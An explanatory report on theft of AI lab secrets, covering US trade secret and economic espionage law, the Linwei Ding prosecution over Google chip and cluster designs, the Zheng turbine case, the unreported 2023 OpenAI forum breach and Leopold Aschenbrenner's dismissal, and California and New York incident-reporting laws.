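# Theft of secrets from AI labs: the Linwei Ding case, the 2023 OpenAI breach and the argument for locking down the labs

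## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and when is taking it a crime?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, keep much of what they make and know confidential. Competitors and foreign governments that want advanced AI would profit from it. At least two thefts from these companies have become public. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied design documents for the company's AI supercomputers. A jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge threw out the espionage counts in August. In early 2023, a hacker read an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, and the company did not announce the breach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has argued that the labs need security good enough to stop hostile states.

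How much a theft from an AI lab matters depends on what the thief took. Under American law, the intended beneficiary determines whether the theft is espionage.

### Weights, algorithmic secrets and infrastructure secrets

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, and can train it further for purposes its maker would have refused. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a thief needs no research programme to get value from a weight file. Weights are also the easiest of a lab's secrets to contain. A company can keep them on guarded servers and off every laptop, so that a thief has to break into those servers, abuse someone's access to them or carry off the storage devices. A thief who succeeds gets only one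 model. A specialist can infer some of the techniques behind it from the file, but the file doesn't show how to build the next model, and newer models will overtake the stolen one.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights" and define them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. The term covers new model architectures, better ways of cleaning training data and tricks that make a finished model run faster, but not weights, raw data or anything already public.

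These secrets are found in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and researchers' heads, often in several of those places. Someone could therefore take the same training method by copying code, stealing a document or talking to one of the people who devised it. Some secrets run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. Others are short enough to give away in conversation. Experts the RAND team consulted thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can work out a few secrets by watching how a product behaves.

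Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times the computing power for the same result. A thief who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, before its inventors published it would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Without chips, data and engineers, though, a thief can do little with a stolen method except sell it, and some methods lose their value within weeks as other developers find them independently.

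Infrastructure secrets are confidential designs for the chips, networks and software that run AI data centres. They are recorded in engineering documents, circuit layouts and code, some of which suppliers hold, since a company that designs a chip commonly pays another firm to make it. An engineer can copy the documents, a hacker can take them from the company or a supplier, and an experienced employee can carry much of the know-how to the next job. A rival who obtained these secrets could skip much of the trial and error of getting thousands of chips to work as one machine. The rival would still lack a model and a method for training one, and a chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip. Infrastructure secrets overlap with algorithmic secrets, because RAND's definition of algorithmic secrets includes infrastructure-level ways of running models more cheaply.

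### Who takes it, and for whom

An insider is someone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it. Most of what insiders do before a theft looks like ordinary work. An outside hacker must first gain access by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving someone. Outsiders can also work through insiders, as when a foreign intelligence service bribes an employee or gets its own candidate hired. Thefts by insiders and hackers differ most in what investigators can learn afterwards. A company can identify the person behind an insider's account and search their work computer, but it may never learn who a hacker was or whom the hacker worked for.

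Both insiders and outsiders may steal for personal gain, for a company or for a state. Federal trade secret law treats the two much the same, although a hacker may also face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Trade secret law does distinguish sharply between theft that benefits a private party and theft that benefits a foreign government.

### What counts as a trade secret

Both relevant offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and concern trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), at 18 U.S.C. § 1839, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret, including designs, methods and code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper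 means. Before 2016 the test referred to what "the public" knew. Congress changed the wording, so a technique that every rival lab already uses is not a trade secret, even if few people outside those labs know it.

Measures to protect a trade secret can be reasonable even if they are far from perfect. *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, explains that they ordinarily include limiting access and telling employees that the information is confidential. The footnoted version (2024) quotes an appeals court which found that the tyre maker Goodyear had done enough by fencing its factory, running a security checkpoint and making visitors sign confidentiality agreements. The court added that a company need not keep information about its machines from the employees who work with them. By the same reasoning,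 a design document that hundreds of a lab's engineers can open may still be a trade secret.

The Justice Department has argued that memorising a secret and then exploiting it can be theft, but it accepts that the Act does not cover people who use skills they lawfully developed. It also says that tangible evidence of copying is helpful in every case. Algorithmic secrets are the asset most likely to leave in someone's memory, so the criminal law probably protects them least.

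### The two offences side by side

Prosecutors must prove the following under § 1832, theft of trade secrets, and under § 1831, the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending or receiving the secret without authorisation | The same |
| Material | A trade secret related to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce | Any trade secret |
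| Beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic, tactical or reputational |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Injury to the owner | Thief intends it or knows it will follow | Not required |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for an individual | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater |

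Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentences as completed thefts. Prosecutors must show that the thief had the benefit and the injury in mind, but not that anyone actually gained or lost. Courts have disagreed about how much the thief must know about the material. Some accept that the thief knew it was proprietary, while others have required that the thief knew it had the general attributes of a trade secret.

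A foreign company does not satisfy § 1831 merely by being foreign. A foreign agent is an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government. A foreign instrumentality is a body that is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by such a government. The word "sponsored" extends the category beyond state-owned bodies, and the outcome of a case can depend on how broadly the court reads it.

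Suppose an engineer at an AI company downloads the confidential design of a chip that the company never sells but uses in data centres whose computing power it rents to customers. If she plans to found a start-up and sell a competing product, prosecutors would charge her under § 1832. Access records and her signed confidentiality agreement would help to show that the design was secret, and colleagues could testify to its value. A pitch to investors would show that she meant to profit and, if she promised in it to undercut her employer, that she knew the employer would suffer. Prosecutors would have little trouble proving the commerce element today. Before December 2012 they might have failed, because an appeals court had read the earlier wording to cover only products sold or meant for sale.

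Now suppose she copies the same files to supply a state laboratory abroad. Under § 1831, prosecutors no longer have to show that she expected to injure her employer or that anyone would make money, and they don't have to show that the laboratory received the design. They do have to show that the laboratory is a foreign instrumentality and that she intended or knew that it would benefit. Ownership records or a state budget would be enough to show the first. A contract, a job offer or messages promising the files would be good evidence of the second.

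In a harder case between these, the engineer founds her start-up in a country whose government subsidises chip makers, and she applies for the subsidy. She plainly means to enrich herself. Prosecutors will treat the application as proof that she also meant to help the state, and her lawyers will argue that it was ordinary salesmanship.

### United States v. Zheng

Xiaoqing Zheng developed turbine seals for General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, and from about 2016 he launched two companies in China to make turbine seals. Judge William Nardini set out the facts and the ruling in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Zheng encrypted GE's design files, hid some of them inside ordinary pictures and emailed them to his personal account. He twice sent GE files to his nephew in China, a partner in the business. In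 July 2018, monitoring software that GE had installed on his computer recorded him encrypting 40 files. He then hid them in a picture of a sunrise and emailed it to himself with the subject line "nice view".

The jury convicted him of one count of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him on two counts of espionage and two of trade secret theft, and could not agree on the other seven. He received 24 months in prison, below the advisory range of 63 to 78 months.

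On appeal, Zheng argued that § 1831 requires proof of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. Nardini disagreed because the statute mentions the foreign government only as the recipient of an intended benefit, so "a volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited" by a state.

The remaining question was whether Zheng meant to benefit China or only himself. A political scientist had testified that China's five-year plan for the period prioritized aero engines and industrial gas turbines, and that local governments aligned their policies with the plan. Zheng's companies sought money from those governments. A funding application that agents found on his computer cited the plan and described the seals as filling a gap in China. In January 2017 he drafted a report asking local leaders to give the project special attention as a national priority. The GE files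 concerned turbines, and some covered the type of seal his companies wanted to make. The court held that a jury could conclude from this evidence that he intended to benefit the Chinese state or knew that he would.

The court also held that jurors could have found that Zheng intended to benefit several foreign instrumentalities. His companies had made or considered agreements with two public universities and with a research institute belonging to a state-owned enterprise. The companies could also qualify as bodies that the government "sponsored", given the funding Zheng sought and the officials who followed their progress. His hope of profit did not rule out this intent, since a person can intend to benefit both himself and a government.

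*Zheng* is a useful precedent for prosecutors, but it has limits. Prosecutors did not have to prove on the conspiracy count that the files really were trade secrets, and the jury did not convict Zheng of any completed theft. The appeals court decided only that a jury could rationally have reached the verdict, so a case built on weaker documents could still fail. The ruling also does not bind federal courts in California, where Google and OpenAI are based, although Nardini drew support from a 2011 decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers that state.

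### Judgment of acquittal

A trial judge can still acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict. Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the judge to enter a judgment of acquittal on any offence for which the evidence cannot sustain a conviction. The judge applies the same test the Second Circuit applied to Zheng, taking the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and considering whether any rational jury could have found every element proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Whether the judge would personally have convicted does not matter. Zheng asked for an acquittal twice during his trial and once after the verdict, and the trial judge refused each time.

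Under the federal rule, whether prosecutors can appeal a judge's acquittal depends on when the judge grants it (Leary and Hooper, 2003, *State Court Procedures Regarding Pre-Verdict Judgments of Acquittal*). The Constitution's Double Jeopardy Clause forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. If the judge acquits before the jury returns a verdict, the government cannot appeal even a badly mistaken ruling, because reversing it would mean a second trial. The government can appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict, as in Ding's case, because a win would only reinstate the jury's verdict.

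## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and why was his espionage conviction thrown out?

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, started work at Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs) run efficiently in the company's supercomputing data centres. Many developers use these chips to train AI models. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the centres' hardware, their software and the AI models they supported, so he did not have to hack into anything to get what he took.

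The fullest account of the theft is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), but an indictment is an accusation, and the jury could convict without accepting every detail. The jury convicted Ding on all seven theft counts, and the judge upheld those convictions. They established that Ding knowingly took Google's trade secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than Google. Most of the other details, including how Google caught him, are the prosecutors' version.

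### The uploads and the two start-ups

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded confidential files at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account.

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The emails showed that Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. He never told Google about his connection to the company. He spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National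 Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, potential investors heard that he owned 20% of the company.

He then started a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the indictment, he founded it no later than 30 May 2023, four weeks after the last upload. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published by the U.S. Department of Justice after the trial, describes evidence that he was already setting it up in early 2023, while the uploads continued. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to thousands of chips so that they function as one machine. Prosecutors called Google's own cluster management system the "brain" of its data centres.

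MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, accepted Ding's application for Zhisuan, and an affiliate of the incubator took a 7% stake in return for capital. On 24 November 2023 he pitched the company to investors in Beijing (The Wire China, 2026). Five days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's "ten-thousand-card" computing platform. "We just need to replicate and upgrade it", the document read, and then develop a platform suited to China.

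The evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state also dates from the autumn of 2023. On 17 November he circulated a slide presentation citing two government policies that encouraged domestic AI development. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Chinese government sponsors such programmes to reward people who bring home knowledge from research abroad. Ding wrote in the application that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo of 14 December set out plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. At trial, prosecutors also presented evidence that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom machine-learning chips.

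### What the files contained

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories:

1. Instruction sets and internal specifications for the four main components of the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs itself
2. The design, performance and operation of TPU chips, and of the machines and larger systems that house them
3. Design documents for the software that manages TPUs and divides work among them
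4. The design, performance and operation of Google's custom GPU machines and systems
5. Design documents for the software that lets GPUs communicate and divides work among them
6. Specifications for a proprietary chip component in Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor
7. Design documents for the networking software that runs with the SmartNIC

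All seven categories are infrastructure secrets, with no model weights or training methods among them. Ding could not have used these files to run Gemini, Google's main AI model, or to learn how Google's researchers had trained it. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which make their own chips, and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. The material went well beyond Ding's specialism, since he worked on GPU software and three of the seven categories concerned TPUs.

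Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely because they count different things. In March 2024 prosecutors alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files, and in February 2025 they raised the figure to more than 1,000. Both figures cover the same period of uploads, so investigators had presumably identified more files by the second indictment. The government's later total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

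Prosecutors called only 105 documents from this material trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. After the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote of "more than two thousand pages" containing trade secrets. That is probably the combined length of the 105 documents, which would average about 20 pages each.

### How Google missed a year of uploads

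In the 2025 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice listed Google's many security controls to show that the company had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Guards and badge readers controlled entry to its buildings. Employees needed two-factor authentication and a recognised device to use the network. Google logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and a data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers out of the network. Other software compared badge records with employees' login IP addresses and alerted the security team if someone appeared to be in two places at once. Google also limited network access for employees visiting China and restricted the most sensitive documents to people whose work involved them.

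These restrictions did little to stop Ding because his job entitled him to open the documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, his method of copying evaded the data loss prevention system. Google had a record of the uploads, but neither its automated tools nor its analysts had flagged them. When its investigators searched his network history, they found a year's worth of transfers, the earliest 19 months old.

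Google first noticed an upload on about 2 December 2023, when Ding, who was in China, added more files to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public Google information. He mentioned neither the earlier uploads nor his two Chinese companies, and he kept his network access for another three weeks.

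If the prosecutors' chronology is right, the statement was false. The earlier files were still in his first account, and he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so after he had signed the statement. On 14 December he also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

Google caught Ding after learning, on about 29 December, that he had presented himself at the investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history. Investigators also found footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office. Google collected his laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, the day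 before his flight.

### From four counts to fourteen

A grand jury charged Ding on 5 March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft, and agents arrested him the next day. A superseding indictment in February 2025 raised the total to fourteen counts, with one of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secrets. Prosecutors gave all fourteen counts almost the same dates, from the beginning of June 2022 to 17 April 2023, and those dates later became the main problem with the espionage case.

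Ding's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in San Francisco said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June he refused to dismiss the counts. Courthouse News reported that he found no requirement in § 1831 that a government sponsor or coordinate the theft, which is also how the Second Circuit had read the statute in *Zheng*. But *Ex-Google Engineer Loses Bid To Toss AI Espionage Counts* (Eslinger, 2025) quotes the ruling as calling it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself.

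Later that month prosecutors lost some of their evidence about Ding's state of mind when Chhabria suppressed his answers to FBI agents. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025), eighteen police officers and agents arrived for the FBI's search at about six on a Saturday morning, broke down the door with a battering ram and handcuffed Ding. Two agents then questioned him in a car without warning him of his rights to silence and a lawyer, and kept him there for more than three hours, apart from an eight-minute bathroom break. They told him he was "free", but Chhabria concluded that no reasonable person in his position would have felt able to leave. He allowed the contents of the devices as evidence because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily.

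The trial lasted 11 days. In closing arguments, the defence told jurors that prosecutors had no evidence Ding meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government. His lawyer Grant Fondo said that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This argument was of limited use against the theft counts, which depended on what Ding intended rather than what he achieved.

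On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence official, called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Chhabria let Ding remain free until sentencing.

In February the defence asked for an acquittal or a new trial. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reported in June that Chhabria had rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (MLex, 2026). He left the espionage counts for a later ruling.

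### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew, at the time of the theft, that it would benefit the Chinese government or a body under its control. The theft charged in the indictment ended on 17 April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies began around September. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria told prosecutors he found it "very hard" to infer from Ding's conduct in September or October what he had intended in April.

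The government offered two answers, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that jurors could infer from the events of that autumn that Ding already planned to partner with Chinese state bodies when he started uploading files in May 2022. The inference was not absurd, since people often reveal an intention only when they act on it. But Ding could also have taken the files to help a private start-up and looked for state customers only once he had a company to promote. His known activities during the uploads fit that explanation at least as well, since he was discussing a job with one private company and preparing to found another.

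Boome's colleague Molly Priedeman relied on the December 2023 download, made when Ding's interest in state partners was already documented. She argued that the uploads and the download were "different means of committing the same crime", involving the same secrets and the same goal. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was itself a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

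The indictment supports Chhabria on this point. It does not mention the download to Ding's computer, and every count covers a period that ends eight months before it. Prosecutors might have avoided this problem by charging a longer period, because Section 1831 also covers possession of a stolen trade secret and Ding still had the files in his account that autumn.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. He called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026). Besides his objection about timing, he found that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government or showed that Ding meant to hand the secrets to any official (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage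 by US judge*, 2026). The evidence from late 2023 only suggested that Ding had developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government".

This second objection is easier to dispute. Under § 1831 any kind of benefit counts, and a state laboratory that buys a better supercomputer has benefited, even if the seller cares only about the price. Zheng also hoped to profit, and he was still convicted. But Zheng was still taking GE's files 18 months after he drafted his appeal to local officials, whereas Ding approached the state after his uploads had ended. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

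Ding's lawyer told Reuters that he was gratified by the ruling, while the Justice Department and Google did not immediately comment. Adams and Brown (2026), two lawyers in private practice, concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted that the decision was awkward for the Justice Department, which had been presenting the theft of AI secrets as a matter of national security. Such prosecutions are still possible, because a thief who signs up with a state laboratory before copying the files would have neither of Ding's defences.

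### Sentence, sanctions and appeal

Ding still faced up to ten years in prison on each of the seven theft counts. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day in prison, about half of Zheng's term, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000.

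In October, the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, citing trade secret theft, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The sanctions therefore did not depend on the espionage counts that Chhabria had thrown out. The State Department made the decision, and Ding's own company was among the targets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

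By then Ding was appealing his conviction, MLex reported. Prosecutors could appeal the acquittal, but they had not said whether they would when The Next Web covered the ruling in August. To win, they would have to persuade the Ninth Circuit that a rational jury could have found that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state during the months when he made the uploads. If they succeeded, Chhabria would sentence Ding again.

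## What happened in the 2023 OpenAI breach, and what is disputed about it?

Ding's theft left a long court record, but almost everything known about the OpenAI breach comes from one New York Times article, published on 4 July 2024, more than a year after the breach. Other papers reprinted it, including the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The article's account of the breach came from two people familiar with it, who spoke anonymously because the company information was sensitive. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, did not dispute that the breach had happened. The article disclosed that the Times was suing OpenAI over copyright.

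### What the Times reported

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, and a caption in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* adds that the breach did not reveal the code behind those systems. By this account, the hacker took no model weights but may well have obtained algorithmic secrets, since researchers share them in such discussions.

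Executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They believed the hacker was a private individual with "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

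OpenAI has never explained publicly how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or how the company discovered it. Nobody has named the hacker, said which discussions they read or established whether they passed anything on.

It is also unknown why OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual. Having "no known ties" to a government leaves open the possibility of ties that OpenAI didn't know about. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with others it had investigated, and prosecutors could have obtained court orders for records that OpenAI had no power to demand. Even if OpenAI was right, a private hacker can sell what they find to a state.

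### Was the silence justified?

The executives held that the breach had harmed no customer and involved no foreign state. They could also have argued that AI was not yet very capable. The Times reported in 2024 that there was little evidence that existing systems posed a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival company Anthropic, told the paper that her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society in someone else's hands. She said it might later speed things up for a bad actor, but called that speculative.

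Some OpenAI employees disagreed, fearing that China or another adversary could steal technology that might eventually endanger national security, even if it was mostly a work and research tool for now. The news also led people inside the company to question how seriously it took security.

OpenAI had a stronger case for not telling the public than for not telling the FBI. If no customer data leaked, it had no customers to warn, and it had an obvious interest in keeping quiet about what its researchers discussed. But it could have told the FBI without announcing the breach. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime whoever does it, and only an investigation could have shown whether the executives were right about the hacker. In Ding's case, FBI agents searched his home about eight days after Google learned of his start-up.

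### Was OpenAI's security good enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about the company's security. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he said he had thought the security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. According to the Times, he argued in the memo he sent to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep its secrets from the Chinese government and other adversaries.

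Bourgeois replied that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims, including his "characterizations of our security". Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT and was still working to understand the risks and stay ahead of them. OpenAI had also recently set up a Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, who also joined OpenAI's board.

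These replies do not fully answer the criticism. Aschenbrenner was asking whether OpenAI could keep out a foreign intelligence service, and a company can invest in security for years and still be unable to do that. Without the memo or an independent audit from the period, outsiders have little evidence other than the breach.

The hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems but not the systems that held the models, so some of its internal barriers apparently worked. That is mild evidence for the company's side of the dispute over the security of its model weights. On algorithmic secrets, the evidence favours Aschenbrenner. OpenAI's belief that the hacker was a private individual strengthens his case, because an intelligence service with more staff and money probably could have read the forum too. Still, one intrusion in early 2023 is poor evidence of how secure the company was by the time he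 left.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss Aschenbrenner?

OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Citing one person with knowledge of the situation, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired two researchers over alleged leaks.

Aschenbrenner gave Patel a much longer account. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that company leaders were very unhappy that he had, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. HR gave him a formal warning. He said an HR employee told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive.

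He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the preparations needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can do. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at OpenAI. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because his team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon.

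He said a lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI and security and about his team's loyalty to the company, and that OpenAI then searched his digital records and found the document. By his account, OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming about who received the document, and that he had told outsiders he expected AGI to become a government project. He said the company told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the earlier warning over the memo.

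OpenAI's official reason for dismissing him was that he had leaked internal information (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*). The company did not respond to the news site Transformer's request for comment on his account (*OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). A month later, Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised, and that "this did not lead to his separation".

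It is also unclear who received the alleged leak. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites The Information for the claim that Aschenbrenner leaked to journalists, but Aschenbrenner mentioned only researchers. Firing someone for a leak to the press would have been much easier for OpenAI to justify than firing someone for sharing information with researchers.

The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI #8* that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext for retaliation, but warned that readers had only his side. Some details support that suspicion. OpenAI had promoted him a few months earlier, and it dismissed him just before he was due to receive shares worth nearly $1 million. He said the company still offered him the shares if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused.

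But OpenAI may have wanted Aschenbrenner gone for reasons unrelated to the memo. He told Patel that he had probably been annoying at times and had come to disagree with the company on important issues. He had also declined to sign the letter that most employees signed during the board's attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was never afraid to "piss off the higher-ups".

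The two accounts conflict on whether the memo contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI might have meant only that it objected to his going over managers' heads, not to the concerns themselves. That reading still wouldn't explain his claim about what he was told when the company dismissed him. The HR warning and any written record of that conversation would help settle the matter, but neither is public.

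### One incident or two?

Bourgeois also rejected Aschenbrenner's description of "this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined". The copy in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser includes that remark, but the shorter one in The Star omits it. Aschenbrenner, however, told Patel that a major security incident "occurred" a few weeks after he wrote the memo. He was already an OpenAI employee when he wrote it, so if both statements are accurate, they describe different incidents.

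His exact start date is not public. Goldman reports that he joined in 2023, some months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending the charity where he had been working. He told Patel that OpenAI dismissed him "right before my cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest. He didn't say how long the cliff was, but one year is usual. Since he was dismissed in April 2024, a one-year cliff would imply that he started in about April or May 2023. By then OpenAI had told its staff about the breach, or was about to.

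If the breach reported in the Times was the incident he meant, he must have joined early enough to write the memo, show it to colleagues and wait a few weeks, all before the hacker struck in early 2023. He would then have passed a one-year cliff before his dismissal. The dates therefore suggest there were two incidents. If so, OpenAI had another major security incident, probably later in 2023, that it has never described, and Bourgeois's remark was true but did not address the incident he meant.

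This is not certain. The Times took his podcast remark to refer to the breach it was reporting, and OpenAI assumed the same in its reply. He might have misremembered the order of events, or learned of the old breach after writing the memo and assumed it was new. Patel's transcript once linked his words to another item, but a footnote now says that this was not the incident he meant, without identifying the right one. The date of the memo and OpenAI's incident records could resolve the question.

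### Would OpenAI have to report such a breach today?

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

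SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the 2023 breach, because a hacker reading staff discussions fits none of the law's categories of reportable incidents. OpenAI would have to report the theft of an entire model only if someone was hurt as a result.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It would make no difference here, because the definition Wiley quotes also covers incidents involving model weights only if they result in death or bodily injury.

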